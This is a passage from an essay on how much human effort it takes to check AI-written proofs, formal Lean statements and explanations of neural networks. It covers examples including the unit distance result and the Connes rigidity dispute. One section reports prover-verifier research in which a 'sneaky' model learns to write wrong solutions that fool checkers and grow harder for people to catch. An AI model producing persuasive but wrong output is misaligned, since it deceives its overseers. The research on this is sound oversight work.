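The original argument uses t different primes. If f is half the degree, each prime gives f pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) combinations. This number outweighs the class number only if t is large. But each of these primes has to split completely at every level of the tower, and requiring this of too many primes could make the tower finite. The model solved this by building the tower from ℓ auxiliary primes and letting ℓ grow. The number of primes it could require to split grows like ℓ², while the logarithm of the loss from the class number, per unit of degree, grows only like ℓ log ℓ. The gain eventually exceeds the loss, but a reader has to follow several estimates to see why.

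Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading this proof that one prime is enough. The digest uses 101 and takes k factors from each pair P and P′, using P anywhere from 0 to k times and P′ for the rest. This gives k + 1 choices per pair and (k + 1)^f combinations. Since k can be as large as necessary without affecting the tower, the proof no longer needs the competing estimates. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also replaced the model's tower, whose degrees grow by powers of 3, with one that uses powers of 2 and simpler notation.

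These changes made the result easier to check but no stronger. The exponent in the digest's explicit example exceeds 1 by only 6.24 × 10^−38. Sawin raised this gain to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), and by July, according to Tao, the record was about 0.0358. The gain is known to be at most 1/3.

The digest is also modular. Its geometric lemma starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and needs only a few numbers that describe it. These include u, which sets a minimum of u^f steps of the required kind, and v, which limits how skewed the lattice is. If u is greater than 36v/π, the lemma gives enough unit distances. A separate lemma from number theory supplies the steps. Someone who doesn't know number theory could therefore check the geometric half and pass the rest to someone who does.

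### Who could check it

Most of the remaining cost is in teaching the concepts. Alon and colleagues trace the argument's main ideas to earlier work by number theorists. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument with primes that split. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to obtain infinite towers, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split at every level. A specialist who knows this work can treat large parts of the proof as citations of known results.

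Comments from two mathematicians show how much the cost depends on the reader. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof because he knew about Golod–Shafarevich towers, writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct, so the teaching term was close to zero for him. Gowers, a Fields medalist known for his work in combinatorics, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, so the teaching term would be most of his total.

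Another author, Victor Wang, thinks verification went smoothly because the digested argument fits in a few pages for anyone who has taken a graduate course or two. He suggests that people might have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been a bit longer. A modest increase in explanation cost could greatly affect whether anyone checks an argument.

The Lean version gives some idea of the explanation cost for a reader whose library is Mathlib. Logical Intelligence's prover drew on 252 Mathlib modules and began with about 30 outside results that Mathlib lacked. It reduced these to two, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and a bound due to Shafarevich, and assumed both. The difference between four pages and 33,087 lines comes partly from the detail that Lean requires and partly from theory that the digest cites in a line because its readers can find it in a textbook.

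### Cheaper concepts for a weaker result

A reader who doesn't want to learn about these towers can choose a simpler construction. Tao describes one, found with the AI model Mythos, that builds its number systems from i and the square roots of ordinary primes. It lets the degree and the number of primes grow together, and gives n^(1 + c/log log log n) pairs. The gain in the exponent also shrinks as n grows, though more slowly than Erdős's. Putting Golod–Shafarevich towers back into the construction recovers the full result, so learning the additional concept gives the reader a stronger theorem.

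The stronger theorem was unnecessary for answering the question OpenAI had asked. In the prompt, which it reprints, OpenAI asked whether some constant C makes n^(1 + C/log log n) an upper limit for all large n. Levent Alpöge later wrote a one-page disproof of that exact statement from more elementary ingredients. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a complete Lean version of his argument that assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. The explanation cost of the answer to the original question was therefore lower than the first proof suggested, but this became clear only after someone looked for an easier argument.

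The concept that takes more explaining may still be worth learning. Mathematicians now call the method of raising the degree "vertical amplification", and Tao mentions a further paper that applies it. As in the invented example, each new use spreads the effort of learning it over more results.

### Measuring an explanation by its hints

In his comments on the disproof, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest sequence of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He calls this "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The expert's knowledge serves as the library, so a result that experts know needs no hint, or just a hint to look it up.

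Gowers suggests a cost of roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hint in bits and t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the hint. The formula uses 2^k rather than k because an expert can replace a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities. If a proof takes 5,000 units of time to find without help and 100 with a 10-bit hint, the cost is 5,001 without the hint and 1,124 with it. A 13-bit hint that saved the same amount of time would not be worth using, since it would raise the cost to 8,292. Gowers adds that surprising hints should count for more than their length. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, but most experts believed the conjecture and would not have looked for one.

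He thinks the hints for the unit distance proof would be short in total. After the first hint, an expert would need to be told to generalize Erdős's grid, and then to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin suggested the last hint, and thought it would help a lot but wouldn't be enough to finish the proof.

This measure describes how hard a proof is to find, but a reader who has the finished proof doesn't need to search. The list of hints is still useful for explanation because it separates the few choices an expert would not have made from the steps an expert could fill in. A good explanation for that reader would spend most of its length on those choices.

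### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Mathematical concepts have definitions that a teacher can start from, but a concept inside a neural network may have no name or definition, so someone has to find it before anyone can teach it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to do both with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

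They looked for concepts as patterns in the network's internal activity, then found chess positions in which each pattern strongly affects the choice of move. To remove concepts that would be hard to teach, they tested whether a second network could learn each one from its example positions. They also removed concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve some of the example positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried further positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have, but that people can learn from it.

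The study is evidence that the teaching term can be finite, and even small enough to be practical, for a concept that no person had described, but it is weak evidence about how large that term usually is. There were only four participants, all among the best players in the world, and practice alone could explain part of their improvement. The concepts had also passed a test of whether another network could learn them, so we learn little about the ones that failed. Someone who chooses better moves also may not be able to explain why they are better, which they would need to do to check AlphaZero's reasoning. The test with a second network is still useful for measuring explanation cost, because it estimates how teachable a concept is before anyone spends time trying to learn it.

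### Proof length as a score for explanations of a network

People also want to check claims about AI models themselves, such as that a model answers at least 95% of questions correctly. The direct proof is to run the model on every possible input, which requires no understanding of the model but is usually far too slow. An explanation of how the model works can make the proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations by whether they shorten the proof.

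*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. Let θ be the numerical weights of a model and E an explanation of it. The researcher turns E into a program V, called a verifier, that calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the model's accuracy:

accuracy of the model ≥ V(θ, E).

V has two scores, one for how close its lower bound is to the model's true accuracy and one for how much computation it needs. Both are necessary because a verifier could be fast and never wrong by always returning 0, which gives no information about the model. It could also find the exact accuracy by trying every input, but that can take too long and uses no explanation.

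Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) that read K numbers and return the largest. If each number has 64 possible values and K is 4, checking every input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs of the model. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then compare attention separately for each of the 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs of numbers. It still has to bound how much error the remaining attention to the smaller numbers can cause.

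They found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism shortens the proof. For proofs of this kind, a tighter limit also indicated a more faithful explanation of what the model does. However, they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about copying the number to the output. The main obstacle was small, patternless differences between the explanation and the real model, which they call structureless errors. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and across several parts of a model these worst cases add up until the limit is useless.

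The models had one layer and lacked some standard components, and the proofs produced no new insight into how the models work. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers, from 2024 and 2025, that also use the method. Even where the method succeeds, the length it measures is computing time. A person checking the claim would rely on the verifier, much as a Lean user relies on the kernel, and would spend their own time making sure that V gives a lower limit.

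### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases might avoid the problem of adding up worst cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported their work, has been developing explanations of this kind. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the proposed score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is given.

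The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, as in Aryal's scores for tokens. A good explanation makes the model's behavior much less surprising while containing little information itself.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. If each output were a coin toss, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise. Listing all the outputs removes the surprise but takes 256 bits, so the total of explanation length and remaining surprise is still 256 bits. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that a 30-bit explanation makes each "true" 99% likely. Each output then has about 0.0145 bits of remaining surprise, or 3.7 bits for all 256, and the total is 33.7 bits. The best explanation in ARC's example takes 23 bits.

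The goal of a two-part code in the same example would be to find the shortest description of the outputs, and a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs "true" is shorter than any account of the real one. Surprise accounting instead keeps the real circuit fixed and is used to assess explanations of why it behaves as it does. Someone overseeing a network needs this kind of explanation because they have to trust the network they will actually use.

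Calculating the remaining surprise requires a rule that turns an explanation into probabilities. In a later research update, ARC tried to state what makes such a rule good. One proposal was that, given the available arguments, the rule's errors should average zero. ARC tested this on two problems, the expected product of random variables that follow a joint normal distribution and the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products similar to a determinant). It ran into obstacles in both, even with a small set of simple arguments. ARC rejected this way of defining a good rule and left open what should replace it. Without such a rule, surprise accounting works for examples like the circuit but has no general definition.

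ARC's researchers have since worked on estimating the probability of events too rare to find by random testing. According to *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the network's internals did better than simple sampling. The team has moved on to theory about simpler networks with random weights. It also conjectures that whatever random sampling can estimate, some algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate at least as well, which it calls the matching sampling principle.

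In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation is written in a formal language, and an algorithm uses it to produce the estimate. This work does not aim for explanations that people can read, and the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It could have a very low total surprise and still take a person longer than a lifetime to understand.

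## Whether the measures predict human effort

A program can compute a description length or a proof size without anyone reading the argument. Either number measures cost only if it predicts how long people take to check the argument and how often they misjudge it.

Researchers could test whether the measures predict human effort by giving readers who know the same library a mix of correct and subtly faulty arguments, all with the same time limit. They would record each reader's verdict and time, and compare both with the measures' scores. Without faulty arguments in the mix, a reader who accepted everything would always be right. Researchers need to record time as well as accuracy because careful readers may spend longer on a hard argument without making more mistakes.

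The test could also show whether the library matters. Suppose half the readers study a new concept beforehand. Adding it to their library lowers the scores of arguments that use it and leaves the other scores unchanged. If the measure is right, these readers should become faster or more accurate on the arguments that use the concept and change little on the rest. A line count would not predict this difference.

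No published study seems to have run such a test on a library-relative score. In the Lean forum thread *mechanical definition of "proof complexity"*, Kirov (2025) asked whether anyone had defined a measure of a proof's difficulty that a program could compute, and the only reply did not name one. Nikolaou's planned survey would not measure checking time. The closest evidence comes from experiments on computer code, judgements of proofs, and timed checks of AI-written solutions to school problems.

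### Code metrics and programmers' understanding

Software researchers have compared code metrics with readers' performance for years, because companies want to know which parts of a program will be hard to maintain. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested 121 metrics on short pieces of Java code. The 63 participants each studied up to eight pieces and reported whether they understood them, which produced 444 evaluations. Those who said yes answered three questions about what the code did. The researchers also recorded how long participants took to decide whether they understood it. No single metric captured how well people understood the code. Combining metrics improved the predictions, but they were still too inaccurate for practical use.

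One of their examples, four lines of code that fetch a cookie (a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser), shows what a score without a library can miss. The code is short and its names are clear, so ordinary readability metrics would rate it highly. But it calls `getCookie(url)`, and a developer who has never used that function can't tell whether it might return nothing or cause an error.

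Scalabrino and colleagues tried to account for this kind of knowledge with eleven metrics for documentation and five for developers' experience and background, but these failed too. They were only rough substitutes for a library, though, because someone's general experience doesn't show whether they know a particular function.

The evidence is better for cognitive complexity, a metric that was not among the 121. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow of a program, such as a loop or a condition, and extra points when one is nested inside another. A loop that contains an "if" therefore gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, while a menu of three alternatives gets 1. An older metric, cyclomatic complexity, counts the possible paths through the code and gives the menu the higher score.

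*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined data from ten earlier experiments, including that of Scalabrino and colleagues, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. The table gives the correlations between the metric and several outcomes. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. If the metric works, it should correlate positively with time, and negatively with correct answers and with ratings of how understandable the code is.

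| Outcome | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

The correlation with time is fairly strong, but it accounts for only about 29% of the variation in time between pieces of code. The correlation with correct answers is close to zero, and is positive in some experiments and negative in others. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensated for difficult code by spending longer on it. If so, people might make more errors when their time is limited, as it is for a supervisor with many outputs to check.

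The combined outcome multiplies a code piece's time, as a share of the longest time in the experiment, by 1 minus its correctness as a share of the highest correctness. A piece that took half the longest time and had 80% of the highest correctness gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The piece with the most correct answers therefore always gets 0, however long people spent on it. For oversight, where reading time is scarce, it seems better to report time and errors separately.

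### Differences between readers

Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over the readers of each piece of code before calculating correlations, which removes most of the differences between people. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) reports that in one set of measurements, people took from 3 to 1,649 seconds to feel they understood the code. It attributes this spread partly to their familiarity with the code, and leaves time out of its predictions for this reason. A library is meant to represent this familiarity, so a library-relative score should explain some of the variation that these studies treat as noise.

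Results from one group of readers may also not hold for another. An earlier experiment on master's students linked some features of code to how well people understood it. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated the experiment using the same code with bachelor's students in another country, and did not confirm the link. A score that depends only on the code is the same for both groups.

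In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used Centaur to predict people's responses in nine earlier studies of code comprehension. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on data from 160 psychological experiments. Its predictions were closer to people's responses than the original Llama's. They also improved more with information about the task and depended less on seeing a participant's previous answers. A model like this could help researchers choose which arguments to test on people, although most of the responses Centaur predicted were answers and ratings, and none were reading times.

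### A test of bits per token

Of the code studies, *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) used the measure closest to description length. Perplexity converts the bits per token that Aryal measured into a number of equally likely choices. Rong and colleagues used a language model for code to calculate each piece's overall perplexity and its highest peak. They compared these with people's answers to questions about 50 Java methods and their predictions of the output of 20 short programs. Correlations with difficulty were between 0.13 and 0.33, and none was statistically significant. With so few pieces of code, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and Rong and colleagues don't claim that the true correlation is zero.

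They also looked at 171 changes that programmers had accepted for making code easier to understand. If perplexity tracked difficulty, the old version should usually score higher than the new one. It did in 47% of cases, slightly less often than expected by chance.

A few very surprising tokens can dominate the score, which is part of the problem. Some of them were in important conditions and loops, but others were just names, fixed values or punctuation. The results also varied greatly with the choice of model, and for some models the correlation was negative. A model's training text serves as its library here, and that text may have little in common with what a particular programmer knows.

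Surprise scores may still help a reader find the difficult places in an argument, even if the total is a poor measure of the argument's overall difficulty. Rong and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that used eye tracking and brain recordings on 24 people and found that readers tended to show signs of confusion at tokens with high perplexity.

### Using a metric outside its tested range

Researchers have begun to use these metrics on AI-rewritten code. *GazeCopilot* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI uses information about where readers look to make messy code easier to read. The experiment measures people's reading time, answers, confidence and preferences, and uses cognitive complexity as its objective measure of readability.

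The three messy pieces of code in this experiment scored 50, 36 and 40. In the data that Muñoz Barón and colleagues analysed, the highest score was 46, and nine of the ten experiments included nothing above 16. The metric's correlation with reading time therefore comes almost entirely from much simpler code. A library-relative score could have the same problem, because researchers can most easily test it on short arguments but would most want to use it on long ones.

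### How mathematicians judge proofs

Most studies of proofs have collected opinions. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. From which ratings rose and fell together, they identified four largely independent dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

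Intricacy is the closest of these to the effort of checking. Proofs that rated high on it were "dense", "difficult" and "confusing", and "simple" was strongly negatively associated with it. "Tedious" belonged to the same dimension as "dense", although a dense proof usually leaves out steps and a tedious one includes too many. A measure of length would give these two kinds of proof very different scores, even though mathematicians seem to find both hard to get through.

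Beauty had almost no correlation with simplicity (0.08), and elegance had only a weak one (0.15). The proofs people find most elegant are therefore not necessarily the easiest to check.

Each participant gave these ratings for a different proof. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein later asked a group of mathematicians to assess the same proof. The mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions, including intricacy. Part of this disagreement may come from differences in what they knew, which a library-relative score could in principle take into account. But some of it may be taste, and it is hard to separate the two without also testing how well each person understood the proof.

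Asking people whether they understood a proof is a poor substitute for testing whether they did. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) gave undergraduates a proof and assessed their understanding in three ways. How well the students said they understood the proof was moderately related to how much they liked it, but two measures based on their performance had almost no relationship with liking. Researchers who rely on self-reports could therefore mistake an appealing proof for one that readers can check.

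### Length and simplicity in AI-written proofs

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared several automatic scores with people's judgements of AI-written proofs. The proofs are written in ordinary language and solve competition problems at high-school level. Three of the researchers compared pairs of solutions to the same problem, and an outside expert checked some of those pairs.

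People judged the solution with fewer words to be more concise only 42.3% of the time. The researchers also tried a measure they call compressibility. A language model shortens a proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and the score is the original word count divided by the new one. A 600-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3, while a 900-word proof that shrinks only to 750 scores 1.2 and counts as more concise. Compressibility agreed with people's judgements 59.9% of the time.

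That figure is low, but the researchers agreed with each other only 57.6% of the time, on a scale where two people choosing at random would average about 50%. They said afterwards that they had often tried to estimate compressibility and found it difficult. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a more compressible proof takes longer to check, which the study did not measure.

People agreed much more about which proof was easier to follow (80.1%). An AI judge that compared the two proofs directly matched their choices 85.3% of the time. When an AI instead scored each proof separately from 0 to 10, agreement with people's choices fell to 66.1%. Library-relative cost measures that assign a number to a single output may have the same problem, because ranking two arguments for the same result seems to be easier than placing one argument on a common scale.

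### Automatic review of library code

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes an AI judge that rates Lean code from 1 to 10 on five qualities and combines the ratings. The qualities are "library leverage" (how well the proof uses what the library already provides), use of automation, clarity of structure, quality of the statement, and agreement with Mathlib's conventions. Before scoring the code, the judge can search the version of Mathlib that the author wanted to add it to.

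Caldwell tested the judge on 218 pairs from Mathlib's records. Each pair had an early version that reviewers had sent back and the version they eventually accepted, and the judge scored the two separately. Of the six AI models tried as the judge, the best scored the accepted version higher in 80.8% of pairs and the worst in 63.5%. In one pair, the early version wrote out a proof of something Mathlib could already supply. The judge found the existing result and marked the proof down. The accepted version cites that result in one line.

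This is evidence that an AI can recognise some of what reviewers want, including good use of a library. Reviewers also care about names, generality and future use, so their decisions don't measure reading time. Individual scores are also unreliable. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed.

### The cost of getting reliable human data

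Even experts disagree about whether a solution is correct. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems for AI, had several people independently grade solutions to 18 questions. On a scale from 0 to 3 for overall progress, two graders gave the same mark 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. They agreed more often on whether the final result was right (93.7%) than on whether the logic was faulty (66.7%). We can't expect a score to predict one grader's verdict much better than another grader does.

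Grading proofs also takes a lot of experts' time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with graduate training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs at university level. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A full test of a library-relative score would need similar care and a record of what each expert already knew.

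### Timed checks of AI solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the largest direct measurement of how training affects people's ability to check an AI, using school arithmetic. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied legibility, or how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. They trained a language model from the GPT-4 family on word problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable.

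The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The sample was balanced between correct and incorrect solutions, and the researchers collected 15,983 judgements. People could reliably judge solutions the model wrote before this training, but they were slower and made more mistakes on those it wrote afterwards, especially on problems the model itself often got wrong.

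Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a prover–verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether solutions are correct. The researchers then train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The researchers train a new verifier on the prover's latest solutions and repeat the process.

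Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those from before training, and more of them were correct. But accuracy on the benchmark was only about 60% with the game, compared with about 80% after training for correctness alone, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax.

The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, but the evidence is from a flawed pilot study. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. If the effect is real, it matters for any score of how checkable an output is, because the same training that makes good arguments more convincing can also make bad ones more convincing.

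A small verifier roughly stands in for a reader with limited knowledge, and its size affected the results. The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that other training settings might have given better results at these sizes.

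This experiment is close to the test needed for a cost measure because it has a fixed time limit, includes faulty solutions, and records both time and accuracy. However, it compares ways of training a model and doesn't test whether a score such as description length could predict which solutions people would misjudge. Nearly everyone also knows the concepts in school arithmetic, so the teaching term of the explanation cost was close to zero, and the results cover only checking with familiar concepts.

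*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the original game.

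The low figure for the original game may have another cause, since Kim and Lee did not let that model reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people, so we don't know whether a person can judge them more accurately.

### The cost of producing a proof

Another proposed measure, verification burden, is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it. People spent about 4 years of work writing seL4, a small operating-system core, and about 20 proving it correct, so its burden was about 5. For an AI, effort could be measured by the number of tokens it generates. If it uses 100 tokens to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10.

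This ratio helps someone decide whether they have the resources to ask for a proof, but it doesn't measure how much work the finished proof takes to read. If a better AI found the same proof with 500 tokens instead of 1,000, the burden would fall from 10 to 5, but the proof would be no easier to read. Rewriting a proof can also make it easier to read, even though it adds to the work of producing it, as when Sernau's team rewrote Alpöge's 17 million lines.

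Production cost can also include human time. *From Sorry to QED* (2026) describes MathEye, a tool that turns missing steps in a Lean proof into yes-or-no questions in ordinary mathematical notation. On 30 problems, people answered a median of 5 questions and spent a median of 184 seconds per problem. People spent this time helping to complete the proofs, and anyone who wants to understand a finished proof still has to read it.

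## The separate cost of checking what was proved

Someone who trusts the kernel can skip a proof but still has to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. This Lean code shows what can go wrong:

```
import Mathlib
def MyEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ r : ℚ, (n : ℚ) = r + r
theorem fifteen_even : MyEven 15 := ⟨15 / 2, by norm_num⟩
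```

The author has written a new definition of an even number instead of using Mathlib's `Even`. It looks right, but it lets r be any rational number (`ℚ`), so every whole number counts as even. For example, 15 is even because it equals 7.5 + 7.5. Lean accepts the proof because every step in it is valid, and no measure of the proof's size would reveal the fault in the definition. Aryal measured only proofs, so two theorems with the same scores could have statements that differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

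How much work it takes to check a statement depends on the library because other people have already vetted the library's definitions. Reviewers have examined Mathlib's `Even`, and later authors have proved results that would fail if it were wrong. Perhaps nobody except its author has looked at `MyEven`, so a reader of a theorem about `MyEven` has to check for themselves that it matches the ordinary meaning of "even".

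Familiar notation needs the same comparison. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists several formal objects that the integral of f from a to b could mean, and these can have different values. If f is always 1, a is 1 and b is 0, an integral that takes direction into account equals −1, but an integral over the numbers greater than 1 and at most 0 equals 0, because there are no such numbers.

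### The statements of OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten AI-written results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of the code a person would have to read. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much as the statements, which OpenAI had put in 12 separate files totaling 55.6 kilobytes. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the code.

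The remaining files are short but hard to check. They contain 218 local definitions, which support 38 theorem statements. The file on spherical codes has 60 definitions for 4 theorems, while those on multicolour Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups have 3 definitions each. All the files load Mathlib but define many of the central concepts locally.

Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the files longer. But Mathlib lacks definitions for much research-level mathematics, so some of the 218 definitions were probably unavoidable. The count doesn't separate definitions that duplicate Mathlib's from those that fill a gap.

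OpenAI's records list the code as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the unit distance result, which mathematicians had understood and checked themselves. They acknowledge that the label doesn't prove that no person read the statements. They point out that people who check a proof line by line usually check its statement along the way, because they can't follow the argument without understanding what it is about. A reader who leaves the proof to the kernel doesn't make this incidental check.

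People may still treat the existence of a Lean proof as a reason to believe the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses one of the ten results, which improves on a theorem he proved in 2016. He presumed the new proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", although he had not yet digested the argument.

### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi identify six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the question people asked:

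1. Quantifier order. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres, one result limits the density inside a ball of radius r to π/√18 + c/r. The number c may differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended result has a single c for all of them. Both versions give the same limit for any one packing as r grows, but only the intended one shows how large r must be for every packing at once.
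2. A substitute statement. The same project replaced density, which is normally a limit, with a claim about finite containers. Someone has to check informally that the usual claim follows.
3. New definitions of standard concepts. OpenAI's file on Connes's rigidity conjecture defines its own version of the group von Neumann algebra, a standard object in that field.
4. A narrower range. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes. The Connes file defines a condition called property (T) using only spaces in the same universe as the group, although the usual definition has no such restriction.
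5. A condition proved for an object whose connection to the intended one is in doubt. Kallel and El Louadi place the dispute about the Connes result here.
6. A new encoding of computation. OpenAI's result on the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point, uses its own definitions of Turing machines and of the class NP. Its claim that the problem is hard depends on those definitions.

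Some mismatches are harmless. *Friedman–Stanley cofinality without Borel completeness* (2026) formalises a substitute statement, but the paper also proves that the result answers the original question.

The universe restriction in the Connes file also seems harmless, although Kallel and El Louadi leave the question to experts. A group has property (T) if, whenever it acts on a Hilbert space and almost fixes some vectors, it also fixes some nonzero vector exactly. The restriction would matter if a very large space, outside the group's universe, could be an exception. But for a countable group, one can choose the almost-fixed vectors so that they and their images lie in a part of the space small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe. If the group fixes a nonzero vector in the copy, it also fixes one in the large space. Connes's conjecture is only about countable groups, so the restriction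 makes no difference. Someone who knows the subject can check this argument in a few minutes, but other readers would first have to learn what a Hilbert space is.

### The Connes dispute

A group is a collection of reversible operations that one can combine, such as the rotations of a cube. Every countable group G has a group von Neumann algebra, L(G), which captures part of its structure. Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, states the conjecture that L(G) determines G completely if G has property (T) and is ICC. A group is ICC if it is infinite and, for every element g except the identity, there are infinitely many distinct elements hgh⁻¹ as h varies over the group. To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's model constructed different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. The code is about 37,000 lines long, including 223 lines in the statement file.

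A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. According to *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen argued that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). He said it contained elements other than the identity that commute with the whole group, which an ICC group cannot have. He argued that OpenAI's lemmas about the ICC condition missed these central elements because the lemmas dealt with a transformed version of the objects. He had not independently checked whether the other group was ICC.

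Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI soon rebutted the critique publicly and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Its text also appeared to be machine-generated, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website.

梦晨 lists three ways Lean could accept the code if Nielsen were right. The code's definition of property (T) might be unfaithful, the proof might cover only part of a group, or the group in the code might differ from the one in OpenAI's description. The kernel rules out an incomplete proof, unless the kernel has a bug. If the group differed from the description, the description would be wrong, but this would not affect a theorem that suitable groups exist. That leaves the definitions, which are all in the statement file.

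Kallel and El Louadi found that the file includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. The kernel has therefore confirmed that the groups in the theorem are ICC, whatever the intermediate lemmas were about. Kallel and El Louadi still treat the dispute as one that nobody could settle by reading the statement alone, which seems to give the critique too much credit. They estimate that someone qualified could read the 223 lines in an afternoon. But certifying that the definitions match Connes's conjecture could take days and would require knowing both von Neumann algebras and Lean.

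As of December 2026, there is little doubt that the conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample, which he found with an OpenAI model but independently of OpenAI's own work. He checked the argument and received comments from specialists, including Cyril Houdayer and Yehuda Shalom. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T) and explains that they differ because only one contains elements of order four (elements that first give the identity when repeated four times). *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives a third counterexample.

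Weisstein's MathWorld entry lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's construction. The critique was still circulating in mid-September, when theHigherGeometer (2026) linked to its 17th version, which maintained that the conjecture was open. No specialist seems to have published a full check of OpenAI's formal statement. The other counterexamples settle Connes's question without that check, but they can't show that OpenAI's 22 local definitions are right.

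### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

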